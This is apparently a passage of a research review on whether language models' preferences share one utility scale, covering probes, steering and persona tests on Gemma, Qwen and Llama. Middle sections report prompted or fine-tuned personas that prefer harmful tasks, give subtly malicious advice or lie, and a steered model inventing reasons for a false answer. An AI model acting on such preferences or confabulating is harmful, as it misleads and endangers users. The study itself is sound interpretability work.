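In a full comparison, a researcher would fit all three models to the same training outcomes and score them on pairs of unseen outcomes from two different domains. The more flexible models can always fit the training choices at least as well, because they include the simpler ones as special cases. A common scale is a shared ordering in which every offset is 0 and every unit is 1, and a shared ordering is a set of separate probes whose weights all point in the same direction. Held-out likelihood removes this advantage, because extra parameters that fit noise make the predictions worse.

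Even if the scales were unrelated, separate probes could do worse than a shared one because each has too little training data. Splitting the 4,000 training tasks by topic leaves only about 286 per probe. Repeating the comparison with more tasks per topic would show whether the separate probes eventually outperform the shared one.

A researcher who wants to predict choices in a new domain can check for a shared ordering with less effort. A few dozen comparisons between the new domain and familiar ones should give rough estimates of the new domain's offset and unit. If the corrected scores then predict the remaining choices much better than the uncorrected ones, the probe ordered the outcomes correctly but used the wrong scale.

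### Choices between outcomes from different domains

The best evidence that choices follow a single scale comes from lists that mix domains. Mazeika and colleagues' 92.0% accuracy for GPT-4o covers random pairs from their whole list. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) counts 30 domains in that list. If those domains were equally large, about 97% of random pairs would combine two of them, so the accuracy mostly measures choices between domains. It would probably be much lower if GPT-4o applied a different standard to each combination of domains. But the average utility of each domain might be enough to predict many of these choices, since a language model will presumably choose almost any gift over almost any disaster.

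Trhlik and colleagues tested whether such a scale stays the same when the task changes. They used 50 outcomes from six domains: human life, money, animals, AI agency, world events and the language model's own fate. Five language models compared all 1,225 pairs in five contexts. In one context they answered the bare question, and in the other four the question came up while they were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models could reason before choosing. The researchers fitted a separate set of utilities for each context and set the outcome "no change" to zero.

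This anchor gives all six domains the same reference point, because "no change" was compared with outcomes from every domain. The sign of a utility usually has no meaning, but here a positive utility means that the language model tends to choose the outcome over no change.

The rankings of all 50 outcomes were very similar across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. Rankings within a domain were less stable, with correlations averaging 0.88 for human life and 0.92 for animals. Some of this difference is expected, because outcomes in the same domain are often close in utility. For example, the choice between preventing a death in one region or another is much closer than the choice between curing Alzheimer's disease and starting a nuclear war. But near-ties don't account for all of it, since in 21.9% of cases an outcome's rank differed between two contexts by more than sampling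 error could explain.

Some outcomes from different domains also swapped ranks between contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other three contexts. A researcher who linked two domains in one context could therefore mispredict choices between them in another, even if a single scale fitted the choices well within each context.

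### Refitting the utilities without one source

When Gilg and colleagues removed each of their five source collections in turn, the utilities of the remaining tasks stayed close to the original ones. The size of the removed collection accounts for much of the variation in how close they stayed.

| Collection removed | Training tasks removed | Correlation of utilities with original fit | Cosine of probe directions |
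|---|---|---|---|
| BailBench | 400 | 0.990 | 0.959 |
| STRESS-TEST | 602 | 0.974 | 0.801 |
| WildChat | 999 | 0.945 | 0.830 |
| Alpaca | 1,000 | 0.931 | 0.705 |
| MATH | 1,004 | 0.935 | 0.748 |

The high correlations suggest that a task's utility doesn't depend heavily on which other kinds of task are in the fit, as we'd expect if the choices follow one scale. But Gilg and colleagues didn't use the refits to predict utilities in the collection left out, so the refits test only whether the utilities are stable. The old and new fits also share every comparison between the remaining tasks, so an unrepresentative answer affects both in the same way and makes them look more alike.

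Correlations were lowest when one of the three largest collections was left out, and having less data could explain this. If opponents were chosen at random, removing a quarter of the tasks would leave about 56% of the comparisons (0.75 × 0.75). Removing 1,000 random tasks would be a useful control. If the correlation also fell to about 0.93, we would learn little about Alpaca from the refit without it. If it stayed near 0.98, the lower correlation without Alpaca would probably be due to the kind of task removed.

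The number of tasks removed explains the changes in probe direction less well. Removing 602 STRESS-TEST tasks changed the direction more than removing 999 WildChat tasks, so the kind of task probably matters. Even so, a cosine of 0.705 is high, since the cosine between two random directions in a space of 5,376 activations would typically have a magnitude of about 0.01.

Cosines are also a poor guide to whether two probes make similar predictions, because the probes' weights can differ along axes where the activations hardly vary. Gilg and colleagues trained further probes on Gemma while it played different characters. The probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.09, but a probe trained on one character predicted another's utilities with an average correlation of about 0.44.

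Knowing whether whole collections moved relative to each other would help distinguish a common scale from a shared ordering. A single correlation doesn't show this. Gilg and colleagues could put both fits on the same scale, then compare each remaining collection's average utility before and after the refit.

### Removing the best direction

Gilg and colleagues' repeated-removal test gives better evidence about what the domains share. They repeatedly removed the latest probe's direction from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on the rest. With ŵ as the probe's weights rescaled to length 1, each removal turns a task's activations x into

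x′ = x − (x · ŵ) ŵ

so the next probe can't use anything that the activations expressed along ŵ.

The later probes still did almost as well as the first on familiar topics, but performance on left-out topics fell sharply once the first direction was removed. Gilg and colleagues conclude that several directions predict utility within the training mix, but only the first generalises across topics, while the later ones pick up topic-specific patterns.

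The first probe's success on left-out topics is good evidence against fully unrelated scales, because the probe couldn't have predicted those topics if each topic's signal had nothing in common with the others. The later probes show that topic-specific information can also be enough for a high score on familiar topics, so Gemma's activations seem to contain both a shared signal and many topic-specific ones.

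The result doesn't show that there is a single utility scale, partly because a probe can add several signals together. Suppose one direction in the activations tracks how harmless a request is, another tracks how interesting it is, and utility is the sum of the two. The best probe weights them equally. Removing its direction leaves only the difference between harmlessness and interest, which is uncorrelated with their sum if the two vary independently and by the same amount. Prediction on new topics would then fail even though the activations had contained two separate general signals.

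The test also can't distinguish a common scale from a shared ordering. Its score for new topics is the average of 13 correlations, one for each topic left out, and a correlation ignores offset and unit. The pooled score from the ordinary leave-one-topic-out test is more informative because a misplaced topic lowers it. Gemma's probe left 30% of the variance unexplained in that test. Even if misplaced topics caused all of it, a typical topic would be off by about √0.30, or 0.55, standard deviations. The real figure is presumably smaller, since some of the error must come from the ranking within topics. This rules out very large offsets across most topics. But if two topics were each off by 0.55 standard deviations in opposite directions, the probe would get many choices between them wrong.

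Gilg and colleagues claim only that a direction with these properties exists, not that it is unique. When Gemma played other characters, the second direction predicted its utilities about as well as the first, with median correlations of 0.55 and 0.58. Gemma's choices also don't depend on the first direction alone, since removing it while Gemma was choosing left about 98 to 99% of them unchanged. Removing a random direction left between 75% and 96% unchanged. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Gemma's choices draw on many directions at once, although removing one direction out of 5,376 may be too small a change to test this.

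### A shared axis for judgements

Neuroscientists have asked a similar question about people. Common currency theory holds that the brain converts the value of different rewards into one neural code so that people can compare them directly. Lu, Song and Wang (2025) take this theory as a precedent in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*. A researcher could test it much as they would test utilities on a held-out domain, by training a decoder on brain activity for one category of reward, such as food, and applying it to another, such as money. A good correlation between the decoder's predictions and the value of rewards in the new category would be evidence of a shared ordering, but it wouldn't show that a given level of activity stood for the same value in both categories.

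Lu and colleagues looked for a common code in language models, mostly in Qwen2.5-14B. They asked the model to support or oppose each of 175 statements on 40 topics, such as that abortion should be a legal option. Using 134 statements balanced between support and opposition, they found the direction along which the model's activations varied most, without training a probe on the answers. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26% of the variance in the activations, and a statement's position along it correlated at 0.892 with the model's decision.

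They then found the main direction for each of two other kinds of judgement. In one task, Qwen judged words as positive or negative. In the other, it judged statements such as "a comes before b" as right or wrong. Positions along the original direction correlated with positions along the new one at 0.964 for the words and 0.995 for the statements.

These correlations show that both directions separate true statements from false ones, but they are weak evidence that the directions agree on finer differences. Both tasks divide the items into two groups, and that division alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose the true and false statements are 10 standard deviations apart along each direction, measured by the spread within a group. The overall correlation would be about 0.96 even if, within each group, positions along the two directions were unrelated. Correlations within the true statements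 and within the false ones would be a better test.

Steering provides separate evidence that the direction is shared. Lu and colleagues added multiples of the original direction to Qwen's activations while it did other tasks. This reliably changed its sentiment ratings of news headlines. It also changed which word Qwen chose from pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no detectable effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". The researchers found similar effects on value and sentiment judgements in all eight models they tested.

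However, the direction may represent agreement more than value. There is nothing good about "a" coming before "b", but Qwen has to agree or disagree with the statement. Lu and colleagues call the direction the "Valence-Assent Axis" because it seems to represent both value and agreement. When they steered Qwen towards a false answer, it often made up reasons to support that answer, for example that "i" comes before "h" in the alphabet.

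A single direction could track agreement in every domain without putting outcomes from those domains on a common utility scale. If Qwen agrees with a statement in favor of an abortion policy, that doesn't show how much it would give up for the policy, or whether it would choose the policy over a horse. A researcher could test whether the direction provides a common scale by computing where Mazeika and colleagues' 500 outcomes fall along it and checking how well those positions predict Qwen's choices, especially between outcomes from different domains.

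### Money as a common unit

Money might offer a simpler way to link domains. If a language model values one outcome at $400 and another at $300, both values have the same unit, and zero means paying nothing. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether such dollar values are consistent within a single domain. They asked six language models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, about flights, apartments and hotels. Each prompt described a user, for example one who mainly wants a low fare, and asked what that user would pay, so the values aren't the language models' own preferences.

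Ford and colleagues asked for the same information in two ways. In one, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the other, they gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between the offers. Suppose the user would pay up to $300 for a flight that costs $220 and up to $400 for one that costs $350. The first offer leaves them $80 better off and the second $50, so the second flight would have to be $30 cheaper.

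The two ways of asking often gave answers that didn't match. The researchers tested nine combinations of domain and user description for each language model, letting each item take any dollar value. For five of the language models, no single set of values reproduced the average answers in any of the nine combinations. For Qwen 3.6 27B, the same was true in four of the nine. Across language models, the two ways of asking gave opposite preferences between offers in 2% to 13% of comparisons, even after allowing for sampling error.

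With enough answers, a test can reject exact consistency over a trivial difference, so the size of the errors matters more than the test result. The best set of dollar values had a typical error of 2% to 6% of the average price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. The hotel errors may be larger partly because the hotel fit had only three free values to reproduce 23 average answers, compared with 19 values for 38 answers in the flight fits, which left it less able to match inconsistent answers. Some hotel offers were also strange, such as a half-star room for $1,000 a night.

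A single dollar scale is therefore a reasonable approximation within the flight and apartment domains. The audit doesn't test whether it holds across them, because Ford and colleagues fitted each domain and user description separately. The prices aren't directly comparable either, since apartments are priced per month, hotels per night and flights per trip. One could test this directly by describing one user, asking whether they would prefer a shorter flight or a better hotel room at given prices, and checking whether the dollar values from separate questions predict the answer.

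Forced choices can also link domains through money, without asking for a price. Trhlik and colleagues' list includes sums from a debt of $100 million to a gain of $100 million, and the language models compared each sum with outcomes from every other domain. When the researchers divided the utility of saving a human life by the utility of a large sum such as $1 million, the highest ratio across the five contexts was typically 1.89 times the lowest. The arbitrary unit of utility cancels in this ratio, so doubling every utility in a context would not change it.

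They interpret this to mean that the monetary value of a life can nearly double from one context to another, but a ratio of utilities isn't a ratio of dollars. If utility were proportional to the logarithm of the dollar amount, an outcome with twice the utility of $1 million would be worth $1 trillion. In that case, a 1.89-fold change in the ratio would mean a far larger change in the number of dollars the model treats as equal to a life.

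## Whether the predictor reads preference or subject matter

A probe that detects only how mathematical or harmful a task is could predict many of Gemma's utilities. Even testing on a topic left out of training doesn't fully rule out such a probe, because that topic may share these features with the training topics.

A more direct test keeps the outcome fixed and changes the language model's preferences. Suppose a prompt makes Gemma dislike kayaks. The description of the kayak stays the same, so a probe that reads only subject matter should give it the same score as before. If the probe reads preference, the score should fall as Gemma chooses the kayak less often.

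### Changing one sentence

Gilg and colleagues began with instructions such as "You adore cheese" and "You hate cheese", covering eight subjects. For tasks about the named subject, the change in the probe's score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task. This correlation slightly overstates how well the probe did, because it combines instructions that push in opposite directions, and a probe that got only the direction right could still produce a high correlation.

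They then made the instructions conflict. For example, they told the model in a prompt that it loved cheese but found mathematics tedious, and the task was a mathematics problem about cheese. The correlation was still 0.88, although the prompt didn't determine which attitude should outweigh the other.

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* also describes refitting Gemma's utilities under the simpler instructions. The probe's predictions correlated at 0.63 with the new utilities, with a pairwise accuracy of 66%. The new utilities correlated at only 0.11 with the usual ones, so a probe that still tracked Gemma's usual preferences should have predicted the new ones very badly.

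The most precise version of the test gives the model a ten-sentence biography of a character to play. Only the last sentence changes, expressing either a liking or a dislike, such as "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" or "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull." Gilg and colleagues scored 50 tasks under both biographies and checked which task's score rose most when the liking replaced the dislike. The task that matched the sentence came first in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. Guessing would put it first about once in 50 comparisons. In Gemma's four misses, the matching task came second, behind a similar task. Both of Qwen's misses involved the same mathematics problem.

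Ranking the changes in score accounts for the possibility that an enthusiastic sentence raises the score of every task. If all 50 scores rose equally, the matching task would have no advantage. It can reliably rank first only if the activations combine the edited sentence with the content of the task.

However, they don't have to combine them into a preference. A signal that the task matches something the prompt praised would also put the right task first. When the model plays a character who loves TED talks, matching and preferring are almost the same thing, so the biography test can't separate them. The test does rule out a probe that gives each subject a fixed score.

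### The evil persona

A persona is a character that a language model plays, usually because a prompt describes it. Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma an "evil" persona, Damien Kross, who enjoys other people's suffering and finds constructive tasks disgusting. They paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless rewrite on the same topic. After each request, they inserted a reply that fulfilled it, then read the probe at the end of the reply. They also applied the text-encoder baseline to the same conversations.

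| Harmful score minus benign score | Default assistant | Evil persona | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 | 5.67 |
| Text-encoder baseline | −3.23 | −1.01 | 2.22 |

Only the probe's score changes sign. Since the encoder also processes the persona prompt, this suggests that Gemma's activations contain information about the persona's preferences that the encoder's representation lacks. But the encoder's gap did shrink by 69%, so the new text alone can produce a sizeable shift. Another persona, Aura, who claims to have inner experiences but has no taste for cruelty, also reduced the probe's gap without reversing it.

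The reversal appeared in only one of the four combinations of language model and text position, so it is also less general than the main result suggests.

| Where the probe reads | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| End of the user's message | Gap shrinks, no reversal | Gap shrinks, no reversal |
| End of the inserted reply | Reversal | Gap shrinks, no reversal |

Gilg and colleagues trained the Gemma probe at the end of the user's message, so the lack of a reversal there is awkward, though it could accurately reflect the persona's preferences. Across the full set of tasks, the evil persona's utilities had a correlation of only −0.146 with the assistant's, so the persona doesn't simply reverse Gemma's preferences. Comparing the scores with the persona's own choices between the paired requests would show whether the gap should reverse or just shrink.

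The probe's response to the inserted replies may also partly reflect whether they fit the persona, since a harmful reply is in character for Damien Kross and a helpful one isn't.

A reversal can also occur without a preference. On statements that Gemma can identify as true or false, the probe scores the true ones higher by about 1.9 standard deviations. When Gemma plays a compulsive liar, the probe instead scores the false ones higher by 1.84 at the end of the user's message. But at the end of the inserted reply, an instruction to lie also reversed the encoder's scores for true and false statements. The encoder never chooses between tasks, so the wording of a conversation must sometimes be enough to cause a reversal.

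Political statements gave mixed results too. Switching the prompt from playing a Democrat to playing a Republican cleanly reversed Qwen's scores, but on Gemma the gap was large under the Democrat prompt and close to zero under the Republican one.

### Predicting another persona's choices

A probe trained on one persona can partly predict a second persona's utilities from the second persona's activations. Gilg and colleagues tested this on Gemma with the default assistant and six personas. They compared each result with the correlation between the two personas' fitted utilities, which is roughly what a probe would achieve if it kept predicting the first persona's preferences.

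The probe did better than this baseline in all 42 combinations. For the evil persona, the assistant's utilities correlate with the right answer at −0.146, while the assistant probe's predictions correlate with it at +0.243. The improvement is clear, but the predictions are still weak, explaining about 6% of the variance.

The baseline is also slightly too easy to beat. Suppose the probe detects Gemma's liking for mathematics but misses its liking for fiction. Its scores would then correlate with the utilities of a persona that loves mathematics and hates fiction better than Gemma's full utilities do, even if the persona prompt had no effect on the activations. A stricter baseline would correlate the persona's utilities with the same probe's scores without a persona prompt. This problem probably doesn't explain all 42 results, but it could explain part of the advantage.

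A transferred probe still mostly predicts the preferences of the persona it was trained on. Across 30 combinations that leave out the assistant, its predictions correlated on average at 0.67 with the utilities of the training persona and at 0.43 with those of the persona whose activations it was reading. The scores move towards the new persona's preferences, but not very far, as we'd expect if the probe reads a mixture of preference and fixed facts about the tasks.

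Training on several personas should reduce the fixed part, because a subject that one persona likes and another hates no longer predicts utility. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 for probes trained on one persona to 0.71 for probes trained on four.

The result for the evil persona may also be fragile. In the earlier write-up, which seems to use the same Damien Kross prompt, the assistant probe's correlation with the persona's utilities was −0.16. The two experiments used different tasks and took activations from slightly different positions in the text, and either difference could have affected the correlation. A probe trained on a milder villain predicted the same persona's utilities with a correlation of 0.68, so Gemma's activations contained the relevant information even though the assistant probe didn't capture it.

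### Personas trained into the model

In all these tests the persona comes from a prompt, so the probe might respond to the instructions rather than to a preference. Gilg and colleagues also tested personas that other researchers had created by further training Llama-3.1-8B, without a persona prompt. A probe trained on the ordinary version of Llama beat the utility baseline for all 11 personas, at the best layer for each. For a persona trained to give subtly malicious advice, the baseline scored −0.14 and the probe scored 0.25.

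The same approach failed on Qwen, so Gilg and colleagues further trained it on 1,485 examples to behave like a sadist. It then picked the harmful task in 78% of pairs. They tested the default assistant's probe on the sadist, and the sadist's probe on the default assistant, using 1,207 tasks that both had compared.

| Probe trained on | Tested on the default assistant | Tested on the sadist |
|---|---|---|
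| Default assistant | 0.94 | −0.10 |
| Sadist | +0.05 | 0.71 |

Each probe works on its own version of Qwen and is nearly useless on the other. If the assistant probe read only subject matter, its scores should correlate clearly negatively with the sadist's preferences, because the sadist ranks harmful topics highest and mathematics lowest. If both versions represented preference along the same direction, the correlation should be clearly positive. It is neither, so the further training seems to have changed how the activations relate to preference.

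The training may not be responsible. Gilg and colleagues measured the sadist under a sadist prompt, so both the prompt and the weights changed. They had tested transfer between prompted personas on Gemma, not Qwen. Applying the assistant probe to the original Qwen under the same prompt would separate the effect of the prompt from that of the training. They also suggest that a larger model may have room to keep its personas' preferences separate, while a smaller one has to reuse the same directions.

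Further training doesn't always disrupt probes this much. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trains probes to separate true statements from false ones, before and after fine-tuning a language model to play each of 30 personas. The probes' weights barely changed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. But the correct answers were the same before and after fine-tuning, whereas the sadist's utilities differ greatly from the assistant's. The contrast makes it less likely that fine-tuning simply scrambles activations, though it doesn't explain what happened in Qwen.

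### Prediction and cause

A probe can predict a model's choices accurately even if the model never uses the information the probe reads. To test whether Gemma uses it, Gilg and colleagues showed the model two tasks, A and B. At layer 23, they added the probe's direction to the activations over task A's text and subtracted it from those over task B's. At a strength of 6% of the activations' average size, the share of answers in which Gemma chose task A rose to about 99%, and it fell to about 1% when the signs were swapped. A random direction of the same strength had no effect.

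They picked the maximum strength after seeing the results, and some of the 150 test pairs shared tasks with the pairs they had used to choose the layer. Neither is likely to matter much for an effect this large. In the earlier write-up, the shift was only about 17 percentage points, on pairs where Gemma was undecided. The probe there came from layer 31, while steering in the later experiments worked mainly between layers 17 and 26, which may explain the smaller shift.

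The same direction controlled the choices of the six personas, with an average swing from about 5% to 95%. It could push the evil persona towards a harmless task, against its instructions. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't just make Gemma follow the persona prompt more closely. But the direction might still make a task more prominent rather than more attractive, which would also make Gemma more likely to pick it. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge they haven't ruled this out.

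Steering had almost no effect on Qwen's choices. At the layer tested, the probe predicted held-out utilities slightly better in Qwen than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.946 against 0.874, but the swing in choices was only 0.06, compared with 0.94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times more strongly raised the swing to 0.17 at most. This was a pilot with only ten pairs. Qwen also sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, and other researchers have found that such models respond less to this kind of steering. Even so, the result is a clear reason not to treat an accurate probe as evidence of a cause.

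Gemma made the same choice on 98 to 99% of pairs after the direction was removed, even at layer 23, where steering is strongest. This is compatible with the steering results. Suppose ten directions each add 1 point in favour of the horse over the parrot. Removing one leaves the horse ahead by 9, so the choice doesn't change. Pushing that same direction down by 20 puts the parrot ahead by 10. Steering can therefore show that a direction is able to change choices, but not that Gemma normally depends on it.

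Strangely, removing a random direction, which was the control, changed more choices than removing the probe's direction did. A random direction typically accounts for only about 1.4% of an activation's length (1/√5,376), and adding a larger random push during steering had no effect. One difference is that the researchers removed directions at every position in the text but steered only over the tasks. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the comparison with random directions is weak evidence about how Gemma makes its choices.

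### Training a probe on another model's activations

A reader of *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* proposed another way to separate preference from subject matter, which is to train a probe on one model's activations to predict a different model's preferences. Any capable language model can represent what a task is about. If Gemma's activations also contain information about Gemma's own preferences, they should predict its choices better than another model's activations do.

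With Gemma and Qwen, there are four probes to train, one for each combination of activations and utilities.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Each model's own activations predict its utilities best | The activations contain information specific to that model's preferences |
| One model's activations predict both sets of utilities best | That model represents tasks better in general |
| Both models' activations do equally well | The content of the task is enough, or the two models' preferences are too similar to tell |

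The two comparisons the reader suggested aren't quite enough to be convincing. The first is whether model A's activations predict A's preferences better than they predict B's, and the second is whether they predict A's preferences better than B's activations do. Suppose Qwen represents tasks better than Gemma does, and its preferences are also easier to predict. Qwen's activations would then predict Qwen's preferences better in both comparisons, even if they contained nothing specific to those preferences.

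Using all four scores fixes this. Let S(i, j) be the score of a probe that uses model i's activations to predict model j's utilities. If it is the sum of the quality of i's activations, the predictability of j's utilities and a bonus s when i and j are the same model, then

S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, B) − S(B, A) = 2s

Everything except the bonus cancels. For example, the scores from a model's own activations are 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. If the two crossed scores were 0.85 and 0.90, s would be 0.03. (Correlations don't add up exactly like this, especially near 1, so this is only an approximation.)

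Nobody seems to have published this experiment for preferences. Gilg, posting as gilg_oscar, replied that language models have similar preferences, which would make the results hard to interpret, and that he planned to try it with sufficiently different models. The later paper by Gilg and colleagues doesn't include the experiment. Their text-encoder baseline is a partial substitute because it predicts a model's utilities from outside the model, but the encoder makes no task choices of its own, so the reverse prediction can't be tested.

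Researchers have run close equivalents of this test for other properties. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations or another model's. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no reliable advantage. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe could predict one model's success from signs of the other's success in that other model's activations.

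They therefore kept the same probes and scored them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still had no advantage on mathematics. The factual advantage was small, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. Its exact size is hard to interpret, because anything an outside probe has learned about the other model's success misleads it on these questions.

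Two related studies found no advantage in using a model's own information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) found that probes predicted which steps of a model's reasoning were important as well from another model's activations as from its own. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and neither was better at predicting itself.

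For preferences, the disagreement test would use pairs of tasks where Gemma chooses one and Qwen the other. The researchers should still train on all the tasks, as Ashuach and colleagues did with their questions. If they trained only on disagreements, a probe could learn to predict Gemma's choice by reading Qwen's preference and reversing it.
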